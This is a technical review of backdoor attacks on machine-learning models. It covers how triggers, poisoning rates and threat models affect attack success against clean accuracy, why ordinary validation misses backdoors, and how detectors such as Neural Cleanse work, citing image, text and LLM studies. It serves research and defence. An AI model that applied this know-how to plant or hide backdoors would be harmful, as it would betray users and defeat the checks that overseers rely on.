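# Attack success and clean accuracy in backdoor attacks on machine-learning models

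## What a backdoor is and why attackers protect clean accuracy

A backdoor is behaviour that someone implants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works normally. In the best-known example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign detector that recognised most signs normally. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Most early work was on images, but by the time Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) reviewed the field in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, researchers had also put backdoors into models for text, audio, wireless signals and the game of Go.

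An attacker wants the trigger to work reliably and the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, since people are unlikely to use a classifier whose accuracy has noticeably dropped. These two goals can conflict.

Suppose a small image classifier sorts colour photographs into ten classes, such as aeroplanes, frogs and lorries. Its developer fits the model's numerical weights to a training set, a large collection of images labelled with their correct classes. Fine-tuning is further training, usually shorter, that starts from weights somebody has already fitted. The developer then measures the model's accuracy on a test set, a separate batch of labelled images kept out of training. Here the test set holds 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class. Sorting images correctly is the model's primary task. An accuracy of 95% is realistic for a version of this classifier without a backdoor. In *TrojanZoo*,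 a software platform for comparing backdoor attacks, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured accuracies between 92.4% and 95.4% for three standard networks on CIFAR-10, a research dataset with the same number of classes and test images.

The attacker's trigger is a small patch of fixed pixels in one corner of an image. The attacker wants the network to classify any image with the patch as "frog", the target class. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker pastes the patch onto some share of the training images (the poisoning rate) and changes their labels to "frog". The other images are unchanged, and training proceeds as usual. The network learns what lorries and aeroplanes look like from the unchanged images, and learns from the altered ones that the patch means "frog", whatever else is in the picture.

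Gu and colleagues picture a backdoored network as one network that classifies images, a second that only looks for the trigger, and a final layer that overrides the classifier whenever the trigger appears. An attacker who must deliver a network with a prescribed architecture cannot add the extra parts, so one set of weights has to do both jobs, and performance on the primary task may suffer. In experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that had specialised in recognising the trigger.

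Pang and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a single quantity to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\ell(f_\theta(x\oplus r),\,t)\;+\;\lambda\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an image and $y$ its true class, $x\oplus r$ is the same image with the trigger $r$ added, $t$ is the target class, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the model's output gets further from the desired one. The left term shrinks as the model classifies images with the trigger as "frog". The right term shrinks as it classifies unmodified images correctly, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. If $\lambda$ were zero, the attacker could accept a model that classifies every image as "frog", which would have a trigger that always works and 10% accuracy on the test set.

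An attacker who only tampers with data has no $\lambda$ to set, but the untouched part of the training set plays a similar role. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) describe the poisoned data as a mixture, with a share $\rho$ of triggered examples and a share $1-\rho$ of clean ones, so ordinary training on the mixture already trains the model for both behaviours. They count an attack as successful only if the poisoned model's expected error, on both clean and triggered inputs, is of the same order as the error on clean inputs of a model trained only on clean data.

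### What the attacker can see and change

*DeBackdoor* (2025) points out that models and datasets have outgrown the resources of a typical developer. Developers therefore often download datasets, pay others to train their models, or start from a model that a stranger has posted online. Each practice exposes them to a different kind of attacker. Wang and colleagues distinguish attackers who only poison the training data, attackers who also interfere with training, and attackers who modify the model directly. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) still uses much the same categories.

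The data supplier has the least power. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) assumes a supplier who can change images and labels in a dataset scraped from the web but never gets access to the victim's model. The victim chooses and runs the training procedure. The supplier can test the attack on a publicly available substitute model, and the victim's model often behaves the same way. By altering about 0.16% of a training set with 1,000 classes, Schneider and colleagues could steer images into an arbitrary class 80.1% of the time, and they report that their backdoored models matched the validation accuracy of public counterparts. It is also plausible for an attacker to gain control of part of a web-scale dataset. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues which found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of such a dataset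 by buying expired web domains that it indexed.

A malicious trainer can do far more. In the outsourcing scenario of Gu and colleagues, the user sends the trainer a training set and a description of the network, and receives finished weights. The trainer may add or relabel examples, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or write weights in by hand. However, the trainer cannot alter the architecture the user specified and does not get the held-out images the user will use to check the result.

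An attacker can also tamper with a finished model. Gao and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a popular pretrained network, retrains it on doctored data and redistributes it. This attacker has the weights and can measure accuracy on any public test data for the model. The attacker cannot control what happens after someone downloads the altered model, and downloaders commonly fine-tune such models for their own tasks.

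These positions overlap. A trainer who writes weights in by hand, for example, is also tampering with the model. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses two categories, according to whether the attacker controls training or only data. Gao and colleagues use six, including one for attackers who compromise a shared software library without seeing the data or the model, and one for collaborative learning, where the attacker is one of several parties training a model together. The difference that matters most for clean accuracy is whether the attacker has access to the backdoored model. A trainer or tamperer does, and can measure how much accuracy the backdoor has removed and train the model further to recover it. A data supplier has to choose the poisoned data without seeing the model trained on it.

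### Counting accuracy and attack success

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{\text{unmodified test images classified correctly}}{\text{all unmodified test images}}$$

Say the honest classifier gets 9,500 of the 10,000 images right, which is 95%. It serves as the clean baseline, a comparable model trained without the backdoor. The backdoored classifier gets 9,420 right, or 94.2%. The difference is the clean accuracy drop:

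$$\text{clean accuracy drop}=\text{accuracy of clean baseline}-\text{accuracy of backdoored model}$$

It comes to 0.8 percentage points here. It can be negative, when the backdoored model happens to do slightly better than the baseline.

To measure the backdoor itself, the tester pastes the patch onto test images and runs them through the model again. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class:

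$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{triggered images from outside the target class that the model calls “frog”}}{\text{all triggered images from outside the target class}}$$

The count excludes the 1,000 genuine frogs because the model should label them "frog" even without a backdoor. That leaves 9,000 stamped images. If the model labels 8,100 of them "frog", the ASR is 8,100 / 9,000, or 90%. The formal definition in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) has the same restriction, though not every paper states it.

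The other 900 stamped images count as failures for the attacker because the model did not label them "frog", even if it labeled them incorrectly. A model without a backdoor would also have an ASR slightly above zero. If it misclassified 5% of the 9,000 images, it would make about 450 mistakes. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 50 images would be labeled "frog", giving an ASR of about 0.6%.

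### Why an ordinary validation test does not find the backdoor

In 2017, Gu and colleagues explained why an attacker would protect clean accuracy. They imagine a user who does not fully trust the trainer. When the trainer returns the weights, the user tests the model on held-out data, which they call a validation set, and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches some target. The target might come from experience with the task, a simpler model that the user trained in-house, or a service agreement. The running example uses a target of 93%.

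This check works well against attacks that damage the primary task. If the poisoning had lowered the classifier's accuracy to 88%, the user would count 8,800 correct answers instead of the expected 9,300 or more and reject the model, so the attacker would gain nothing from a 90% ASR. Gu and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier attack by Shen and colleagues on collaboratively trained models. Poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class with a 99% success rate, but a validation set would reveal the model's poor performance, so it would be unlikely to be deployed.

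The classifier passes with 94.2% accuracy, but this is no evidence about the backdoor because none of the 10,000 test images has the patch on it. Two models can give the same outputs on all of those images and still differ on every stamped copy. A larger test set of the same kind, even a million clean photographs, would measure clean accuracy more precisely but still contain no patch.

A user who does not know the trigger cannot compute an ASR. Stamping the test images with a yellow square in the lower right corner tests only for that trigger, and the backdoor may use a different one. Wang and colleagues show other triggers on a road sign, including a cartoon cat blended into the picture and a distortion too slight for the eye to notice. Researchers can report ASRs in their papers because they planted the backdoors themselves.

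Gu and colleagues supported the argument with two sets of experiments. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network without a backdoor classified 99.5% of digits correctly. They then trained backdoored networks for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The backdoored networks' error rates on clean digits were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without a backdoor, and in some cases 0.05 points lower. Each backdoored network gave the attacker's chosen label to all but at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger. They concluded that "validation testing alone is not sufficient to detect our attack".

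The results were less clear-cut in the road-sign experiment, where the detector without a backdoor had an average accuracy of 90.0% over three broad classes of sign. Three backdoored detectors, whose triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, and classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues call these averages comparable to the baseline, and a user who only checked that the average was above 85% would accept all three detectors. But the bomb version lost 2.9 points, nearly all of it because accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A simple breakdown of accuracy by class would have shown the user that something was wrong, though not what the cause was.

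A more recent experiment puts the detectable and the undetectable kind of poisoning next to each other. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set with pictures of clothing. In one condition they gave a share of the training images random wrong labels (label flipping). In the other they pasted a white 3×3 square onto the same share of images and relabelled them to a single target class. With one training image in five altered, the results were these:

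| Dataset and model | Accuracy drop, label flipping (points) | Clean accuracy drop, backdoor (points) | ASR of backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 7.05 | 0.25 | 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 4.95 | 1.15 | 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 5.00 | 0.95 | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 6.00 | 3.30 | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100% |

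For logistic regression on MNIST, flipping labels lowered clean accuracy by seven percentage points, enough to make any user with a sensible threshold suspicious. The backdoor lowered it by only a quarter of a point, or five of the 2,000 test images. However, flipped labels barely affected the random forest's accuracy, so a good score does not rule out even crude sabotage of the training data. The backdoor also lowered the linear SVM's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 3.3 points, enough for a user with a reliable baseline to notice. These experiments used small models, small images, a single random seed and a high poisoning rate, so the exact figures will not carry over to large networks.

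Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, examined the same gap inside a language model. They ran a clean model and a poisoned one on text with and without the trigger, and measured how far each model's internal scores favoured the attacker's label over the true one. For three attacks on a news-classification task, adding the trigger to the clean model's input shifted this balance by 0.3 to 0.7. Switching to the poisoned model but keeping the text clean shifted it by at most 2.9. Making both changes shifted it by 15 to 27, and at least 86.6% of that shift was an extra effect that neither change produced alone. An ordinary accuracy test runs the poisoned model on clean text, where very little of the shift appears.

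Clean test data do not contain the trigger, so a backdoored model looks normal to anyone who monitors overall accuracy. This point has held up since 2017, and Han and colleagues still assume it in their 2026 work on defences.

### Two senses of "hide"

Writers on backdoors use words like "stealthy" and "evasive" in two senses. The sense that matters when ASR and clean accuracy appear side by side is that the attacker keeps clean accuracy close to the clean baseline, so the user's ordinary test gives no reason for suspicion. Attackers who train on benign or retained data to restore lost accuracy are trying to be stealthy in this sense.

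An attacker may also try to evade tools built to find backdoors, which do not rely on the accuracy score. This problem has its own literature, and Wu and colleagues treat backdoor detection as a separate task for the defender. Neural Cleanse, one of the detectors in Pang and colleagues' platform, searches each class for the smallest change that would make the model assign images from other classes to it. If "frog" needs an abnormally small change, an attacker may have planted a shortcut to that class. STRIP mixes an incoming image with clean ones and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously fixed.

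Pang and colleagues use "evasiveness" both for how little a backdoored model differs from a benign one on clean inputs and for how well an attack withstands the defences deployed against it. The first does not guarantee the second. The classifier in the running example could match its baseline exactly, with 9,500 correct answers out of 10,000, and Neural Cleanse might still flag it.

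## How implanting a backdoor damages the primary task

The backdoored classifier in the running example gets 80 more test images wrong than the clean one, although none of the test images has the patch. This can happen in four ways. The network may respond to something in a clean image as if it were the trigger. The backdoor may occupy weights that the network needed for ordinary images. The attacker's altered labels may have directly trained the network to make errors. And if the attacker started from a trained network, the extra training may have undone part of the original training. Several of these can occur in the same model, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate their effects.

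### Clean images that set off the detector

In an ordinary poisoning attack, all the weights change together during training, so it is hard to trace an error to its cause afterwards. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, studied an attack that confines the backdoor to a small part of a network already in use. The attacker knows the network's architecture but not its weights, and replaces a narrow strand running through it, usually one channel wide (a channel is one of the parallel feature detectors in each layer). The replacement is a tiny network that the attacker has trained to output roughly zero for a clean image and a large number for an image with the trigger. This output feeds only into the score for the target class. The rest of the network keeps its original weights, except on its links to the strand.

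A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest one. After the replacement, the score for "frog" is roughly

$$s'_{\text{frog}}(x)\approx s_{\text{frog}}(x)+b(x)$$

where $s_{\text{frog}}(x)$ is the original score and $b(x)$ is the output of the attacker's small detector. Suppose a clean photograph of a lorry scores 12 for "lorry" and 5 for "frog". The answer stays right as long as $b(x)$ is below 7. If the lorry has a bright sticker that looks a bit like the patch, and the detector outputs 9, then "frog" wins with 14.

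Qi and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to false positives, in which the detector fires on clean images, and to the loss of the part of the network that was overwritten. The number of false positives depends on how well the detector separates clean images from triggered ones. A one-channel detector can usually separate them when the trigger is a fixed patch. Qi and colleagues also tried a trigger modelled on Instagram's Gotham filter, which changes the look of the whole picture. Even a three-channel detector gave overlapping outputs for filtered and unfiltered images, so the attacker had to balance false positives against missed triggers.

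They report eight such choices for one network, VGG-16, on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. The original network had an accuracy of 73.4%. With the most cautious setting, accuracy was 70.2% and the filter worked only 18.0% of the time. With the most aggressive one, the ASR rose to 92.4% and accuracy fell to 63.0%. The attacker had overwritten the same strand in all eight cases, so the 7.2 points between these two accuracies come from the detector firing on clean images, and not from missing weights. (The patch trigger, on the same network, cost 0.7 points at an ASR of 99.9%.)

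The same experiment also recorded top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the five highest scores. It fell by only 0.2 points between the most cautious and the most aggressive setting. False activation would produce this pattern, because a spurious boost that lifts "frog" to first place pushes the true class down only to second, which still counts as correct under top-5. This explanation is an inference from the figures, but it is hard to see what else would lower top-1 accuracy so much more than top-5.

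Lowering the target class's baseline score suppresses false positives, but Qi and colleagues note that if the attacker lowers it too far, the model also misclassifies genuine members of the target class, such as real frogs when the target class is "frog".

### Weights that the primary task needed

Even a perfect detector, one that never activates on a clean image, takes up capacity in the network. Overwriting one channel removes about 0.2% of a layer with 512 channels, but over 6% of a layer with 16. Qi and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why small networks are damaged more: a wide network has channels to spare, while in a small, compact one even a single channel matters to the primary task.

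They ran ten trials for each architecture on each dataset, all with the patch trigger, and the ASR was at least 99.4% in every one. The clean accuracy drops varied far more:

| Dataset and network | Median drop (points) | Smallest and largest drop in ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-40 | 0.64 | 0.05 to 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 3.45 | 1.36 to 65.45 |
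| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 9.37 | 5.85 to 19.30 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1.28 | 0.58 to 4.06 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 5.68 | 2.27 to 18.35 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 | 13.56 | 7.78 to 32.91 |

VGG-16 and Wide-ResNet-40 are wide networks, the other two ResNets are narrower, and MobileNet-V2 is compact. The paper's introduction gives a drop of 0.02% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which matches the smallest drop in the ten trials. The median drop is about twelve times as large but still small.

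The ImageNet rows are the best evidence for the lost-weights explanation. Each row uses one pretrained network and one detector, and only the strand the attacker overwrote changed between trials. The detector's false positives should therefore be about the same in all ten trials, so the differences in accuracy show how much the network relied on the overwritten weights. For MobileNet-V2, accuracy after the attack ranged from 64.1% down to 39.0%. The CIFAR-10 trials used ten separately trained networks per architecture, and one ResNet-110 fell from 93.3% to 27.9%. An attacker who cannot see the weights cannot know beforehand which strands are expendable.

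The damage also depends on how difficult the primary task is. Qi and colleagues attacked a large face-recognition network that had to tell only ten people apart. Its clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, and in one trial it rose by 0.2.

These figures probably overstate the damage a backdoor does when the attacker implants it during training. Here the attacker overwrites a random strand, and nothing else in the network adjusts to make up for the loss. Ordinary training can put the trigger detector where it does least harm and adapt the other weights around it. Gu and colleagues found filters that had specialised in the trigger, which took up some of the network's capacity, but their digit classifier lost hardly any accuracy. Some of MobileNet-V2's losses may also come from false positives, because the attacker's detector had to be a one-channel version of the same compact design. On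 ImageNet, the detector's outputs for clean and triggered images were less than 0.1 apart before the attacker rescaled them.

### Labels that contradict the pictures

When an attacker adds a patch to an image of a lorry and labels it "frog", the network can learn to associate the patch with "frog" while still classifying unpatched lorries correctly. Without the patch, the image is a mislabelled training example.

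*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an attack made entirely of such errors. A company collects its own images and pays outsiders to label them, so a dishonest labeller can change labels but not images. The labeller picks a feature that some images already have, such as being taken on a cloudy day, and gives all of those images the target label. In the experiments, the feature was a weighted sum of pixel values in the bottom right corner, and the attack relabelled the 2% to 5% of training images with the highest sums. To trigger the backdoor in a network trained on these labels, the attacker can either find an image that naturally has the feature or adjust the corner of another image until it does.

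A backdoor triggered by a natural feature lowers clean accuracy because the feature, unlike a yellow patch, also appears in a normal test set. The network may classify any clean lorry that has the feature as a frog. With 5% of labels altered, a small residual network (ResNet-20) put 89.9% of the non-frog test images with the feature into the target class. If the feature is as common in the test set as in the training set, 500 of the 10,000 test images have it. About 450 of those are not frogs, and the network would misclassify about 405 of them. Accuracy would fall by roughly four points, or slightly less, because a network without the backdoor would also get some of those images wrong. That loss would take the running example from 95% to about 91%, below the user's target of 93%.

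*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* calls the fall in accuracy "quite slight" and gives no number for it in the text, but reports that accuracy falls further as the poisoning rate rises. The estimate of four points rests on an assumption about the test set, so it may be somewhat off, but the better the backdoor works on images that naturally contain the feature, the more clean test images the network gets wrong. A small transformer network learned the feature less well, sending 62.7% of such images to the target class, and by the same calculation it would lose only about 2.8 points.

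Plain label flipping is a useful comparison because it also leaves the images unchanged but implants no backdoor. In the MNIST experiments by Khan and Abusager, logistic regression suffered far more from 20% flipped labels than a random forest did. At 5%, the rate in the clean-image attack, logistic regression lost 2.4 points, a linear support vector machine 2.75 and the forest 0.55. The models and datasets differ from those of the clean-image attack, so the sizes of the losses are only roughly comparable. It is more useful to compare which models can resist each attack.

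Random label flipping scatters the errors, so even at the highest rate that Khan and Abusager tried, at least four in five labels are still correct among any group of similar-looking digits. In a learner that averages over many examples, the correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones, which is likely why the forest, a vote among 100 decision trees, held up so well. The clean-image attack alters only one label in twenty overall, but nearly every image with the chosen feature is labeled "frog". A model that tolerates random errors will still learn to associate that feature with "frog", because the training data consistently support that rule.

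Khan and Abusager infer from macro-F1 that label flipping did broad damage instead of hitting a few classes. Macro-F1 averages a score computed for each class, which combines how many of the class's members the model finds with how often the model is right when it names that class. Macro-F1 fell by about as much as accuracy did, but this is weak evidence of broad damage. When the classes are of similar size, macro-F1 stays close to accuracy whether or not the errors are concentrated, and a three-point loss of accuracy confined to one class would lower it by only slightly more than three points. The better argument for broad damage is that Khan and Abusager chose the images and the wrong labels at random.

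### Forgetting during further training

If an attacker starts from a finished network instead, further training can make it forget the primary task. Suppose the attacker trains the clean classifier further on nothing but patched images, all labelled "frog". Every example pushes the "frog" score up. The network can achieve this by learning to recognise the patch, but it can also raise the "frog" score for every image, and nothing in the training penalises that. The updates also change weights that the network uses to recognise lorries. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses an old task while learning a new one because both depend on the same weights.

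Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, measured a milder version. Their attacker has a finished network and a small sample of its training data, and trains on a mixture of clean and triggered examples. Top-1 accuracy is ordinary clean accuracy, and these were the results for the plain version of the attack:

| Task | Data available to the attacker | Clean accuracy before | After | ASR |
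|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 640 images | 94.72% | 93.58% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 640 images | 78.79% | 75.90% | 96.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 640 images | 66.27% | 53.39% | 90.1% |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 64 sentences | 92.32% | 87.61% | 99.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 64 sentences | 93.59% | 78.91% | 99.96% |

When the attacker had all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images instead of 640, accuracy after the attack was 94.79%, slightly higher than before. The network could therefore learn the backdoor and still perform the primary task, and the loss with 640 images came from having too little clean training data. It is less clear how much the trigger contributed to that loss. Training a finished network on 640 clean images alone might also reduce accuracy, because the network would overfit that small sample, but the main results do not include this comparison. They also do not include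 training on triggered images alone, which would presumably reduce accuracy further.

Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the weights barely move in this kind of attack. Starting from the clean CIFAR-10 network, the plain attack shifted them by a total distance of 1.5 with 640 images and 2.1 with the full dataset. A backdoored network trained from random starting weights ended up 44 away from the clean one. A short calculation shows why small shifts do so little harm on average. Let $\theta$ be the finished weights, $\delta$ the change, and $L$ the average loss on clean data (the penalty that training minimises). Training stops near a minimum, where the slope of $L$ is zero, so only the curvature matters:

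$$L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. If the attacker needs only half the shift in the weights, the harm to the primary task falls to a quarter. Moving the weights in directions where $H$ is close to zero does almost no harm.

However, the slope is zero only for the average. Each image has a slope of its own, and these cancel when one adds them up. A shift that leaves the average loss where it was will therefore make the network a little better on some images and a little worse on others. For most of them this changes nothing, because the network is far from undecided. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for a simple linear classifier that makes the point precisely:

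$$\Delta L\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,j}\tfrac14\,p_i\,p_j\,(\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j)^2\Big]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is the change in that class's score. If the classifier is torn evenly between "lorry" and "aeroplane", the product $p_ip_j$ for the two classes is 0.25. If it is 99% sure of "lorry", the product is about 0.01. The same change in scores thus contributes some 25 times as much to the loss on the undecided image, and that is also where the answer is likely to flip.

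A backdoored network can match the original's accuracy without giving the same answers. Zhang and colleagues correlated the two networks' right and wrong answers on each test image. For the network tuned on the full dataset, which had slightly gained accuracy, the correlation was 0.739, where 1 would mean that both networks got exactly the same images right. If each answer counts only as right or wrong, this means the tuned network got about 130 of the 10,000 test images newly wrong and slightly more newly right. The network tuned on 640 images got about 225 newly wrong and 110 newly right, and its 1.14-point drop in clean accuracy reflects only the difference.

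The backdoor does not cause all of this churn. The backdoored network trained from random starting weights had nearly the same accuracy as the clean one but a correlation with it of only 0.547, and two clean networks trained from different starting points would also disagree on many images. Without measuring that disagreement between clean networks, one cannot say how much of the churn is unusual. Zhang and colleagues treat the churn as a side effect worth removing, and their method of keeping the outputs on clean data unchanged belongs with the other repairs.

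### When the two tasks get in each other's way

In theory, the primary task and the backdoor task need not conflict. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. The two tasks then have the same relative probabilities on every input without the trigger and differ only on inputs with it. A function that gives the right answer on clean images and "frog" on triggered ones satisfies both tasks, provided no image counts as both clean and triggered. Theorems about when a backdoor does no damage to the primary task build on this observation. But a real network has limited capacity and generalises from its training data, so what it learns about triggered images can affect its predictions on clean ones.

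To say how far apart two tasks $P$ and $Q$ are, Tang and colleagues define the distance

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_{h}\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[h(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[h(x,y)]\big)$$

where $h$ can be any function that gives each pair of image and label a score between 0 and 1. One can think of $h$ as a referee trying to tell which task a pair came from. The distance is 0 if even the best referee learns nothing, and 1 if the two tasks never produce the same pair. If a tenth of the pairs in the backdoor task are patched images labelled "frog", and patched images never occur in ordinary data, the best referee just looks for the patch and the distance is 0.1.

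They also define a ratio, $\kappa$, which is how often ordinary data contain the inputs the attacker would alter, divided by how often they contain the triggered versions. A high $\kappa$ means triggered inputs look unlike anything the model normally sees. They estimate $\kappa$ at about 400 for a simple visible patch on CIFAR-10 and at tens of millions for an attack that blends two pictures into one. These estimates depend on a generative model of the images, so only their orders of magnitude mean much. In the clean-image attack, about one image in twenty has the feature naturally, so $\kappa$ could be as low as 20. Tang and colleagues rule out values below 1, because a backdoored model would then disagree with a benign one on a large share of ordinary inputs.

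They use the distance to predict how easily a defender can detect a backdoor, not to predict clean accuracy. Still, it helps to explain when the tasks interfere, because closeness has two opposite effects. If triggered inputs are close to ordinary ones, they are harder for the network to distinguish. One attack in their comparison trains the network so that triggered and clean images look alike in its internal features. Its ASR was 83% with 500 poisoned images and 8% with 25, compared with nearly 100% and 39% for the simple patch. Tang and colleagues suggest that this kind of closeness makes the trigger harder to learn. The Gotham filter is an example of how the same difficulty can lower clean accuracy when the attacker insists on a high ASR anyway.

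The weights have to move further when the backdoor task is far from the primary task. Tang and colleagues treat the backdoor as a second task that the network learns after the primary one. They prove that, for a fixed trigger and a particular poisoning rate, the distance between benign and backdoored weights has a lower limit that grows with the distance between the tasks. The proof approximates the network's output as changing linearly with its weights. Larger weight changes give the network more opportunity to forget the primary task, but they do not necessarily reduce accuracy. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the network that ended up 44 away from the clean one had an accuracy of 94.74%.

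The direction of the shift probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues show for a logistic regression model that the necessary shift is small if the trigger is strong and sits on parts of the input that hardly vary in clean data, such as a blank corner of an image or a rare word. The primary task gets little information from those parts, so the weights attached to them can change with little effect on it. A patch in an empty corner meets this condition and is also easy to tell from clean images, which largely explains why such a crude trigger does so little damage to clean accuracy. A filter over the whole image, by contrast, changes the pixels the network uses to recognise a lorry.

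### Telling the causes apart

A confusion table has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the images with that combination. An evaluator can compare the suspect model's table with a clean baseline's to see which classes the suspect model confuses more often. The patterns below are predictions from the mechanisms, not measured results. "Frog" again stands for the target class, which the evaluator would not know and would have to look for among all ten columns.

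| Cause | Where the extra errors fall | Accuracy on real frogs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images resemble triggered ones | "Frog" column, from the classes that look most like the trigger | Same or slightly higher |
| Backdoor displaces needed weights | Rows of the classes that relied on those weights, mostly towards similar classes | May fall like any other |
| Random wrong labels | Thinly over the whole table | Falls about as much as the rest |
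| Wrong labels tied to a natural feature | "Frog" column, from many classes | Same or slightly higher |
| Forgetting after training on triggered images only | "Frog" column, possibly from every class | Probably higher |
| Forgetting after training on a small mixed sample | Classes that the sample represents badly | Depends on the sample |

Concentrated errors are much easier to see than scattered ones. The clean classifier labels about 50 of the 9,000 non-frog images "frog". If all 80 extra errors of the backdoored classifier are also false "frog" labels, the count rises to about 130, far outside chance variation. If the same 80 errors are spread evenly over the 90 cells of the confusion matrix that count mistakes, each cell gains less than one image on average, and no evaluator would notice.

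A full "frog" column has several possible explanations, so the evaluator has to look at the images in it. In the clean-image attack, the relabelled images came from all the other classes, with lorries somewhat overrepresented, so knowing an image's original class would help little. If the misclassified images share some feature, the next step is to find training images with the same feature and check their labels by hand. Wrong labels suggest a dishonest labeller. If the labels are right, the network is more likely reacting to the feature because it resembles a trigger that is elsewhere in the data or that somebody added to the network later.

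The second-ranked class can also help identify false activation, under which the true class should usually come second, as it seems to have done with the Gotham filter. When the attacker overwrote strands of MobileNet-V2 on ImageNet, the median loss was 13.6 points in top-1 accuracy and 9.3 in top-5, so in many cases the true class was no longer even in the top five. The Tiny-ImageNet network that Zhang and colleagues tuned on 640 images falls between these two cases, with losses of 12.9 and 4.2 points. For a classifier with only ten classes, top-2 accuracy would be a better test than top-5.

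Forgetting is easiest to recognise when the evaluator still has the original network, for instance because a contractor was supposed to fine-tune it. The evaluator can run both networks on the same images and count how many predictions changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Many changes both ways with little net loss suggest a general drift of the weights. Honest fine-tuning also causes drift, so the comparison can indicate how the accuracy was lost but not whether anyone implanted a backdoor.

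The road-sign detector that Gu and colleagues backdoored with a picture of a bomb lost 12 points on speed-limit signs, which were its target class. False activation would not explain this drop, because it would have made the detector mistake other signs for speed-limit signs. One possible explanation is the overcorrection that Qi and colleagues describe. After training on many images labelled "speed limit" that carried a bomb sticker, the network may have required stronger evidence to give that label to a sign without one. The loss of shared weights could also have caused the drop. Knowing what the detector mistook the speed-limit signs for would help distinguish these two explanations.

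## Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

A backdoor can damage the primary task in four ways, but this doesn't mean that every backdoor must. The usual argument that a loss is unavoidable is based on capacity. A network of a given size can represent only a limited range of functions, so any capacity the backdoor uses is unavailable to the primary task. If so, an attacker could raise the ASR only by lowering clean accuracy.

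Limited capacity makes a loss of accuracy unavoidable only if the primary task uses all of it. A model that can represent only the clean classifier has no room for a backdoor, but if some capacity is left over, the backdoor can use it without reducing clean accuracy. The capacity argument also leaves out a loss that doesn't depend on capacity. If some triggered images look exactly like clean images that should get a different label, even a network of unlimited size must get one or the other wrong.

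### When triggered and clean inputs overlap

Suppose the classifier's input is a single number instead of a photograph. Frogs have values spread evenly from 0 to 10, lorries have values spread evenly from 10 to 20, and the two classes are equally common. The trigger adds a fixed amount to the number. The attacker applies the trigger to some lorries, labels them "frog" and puts them in the training set.

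If the trigger adds 12, the altered lorries lie between 22 and 32, where there are no clean examples. The best possible classifier for the poisoned data predicts "frog" below 10, "lorry" from 10 to 20 and "frog" from 22 upwards. It makes no mistakes on clean data and has an ASR of 100%, whatever the poisoning rate.

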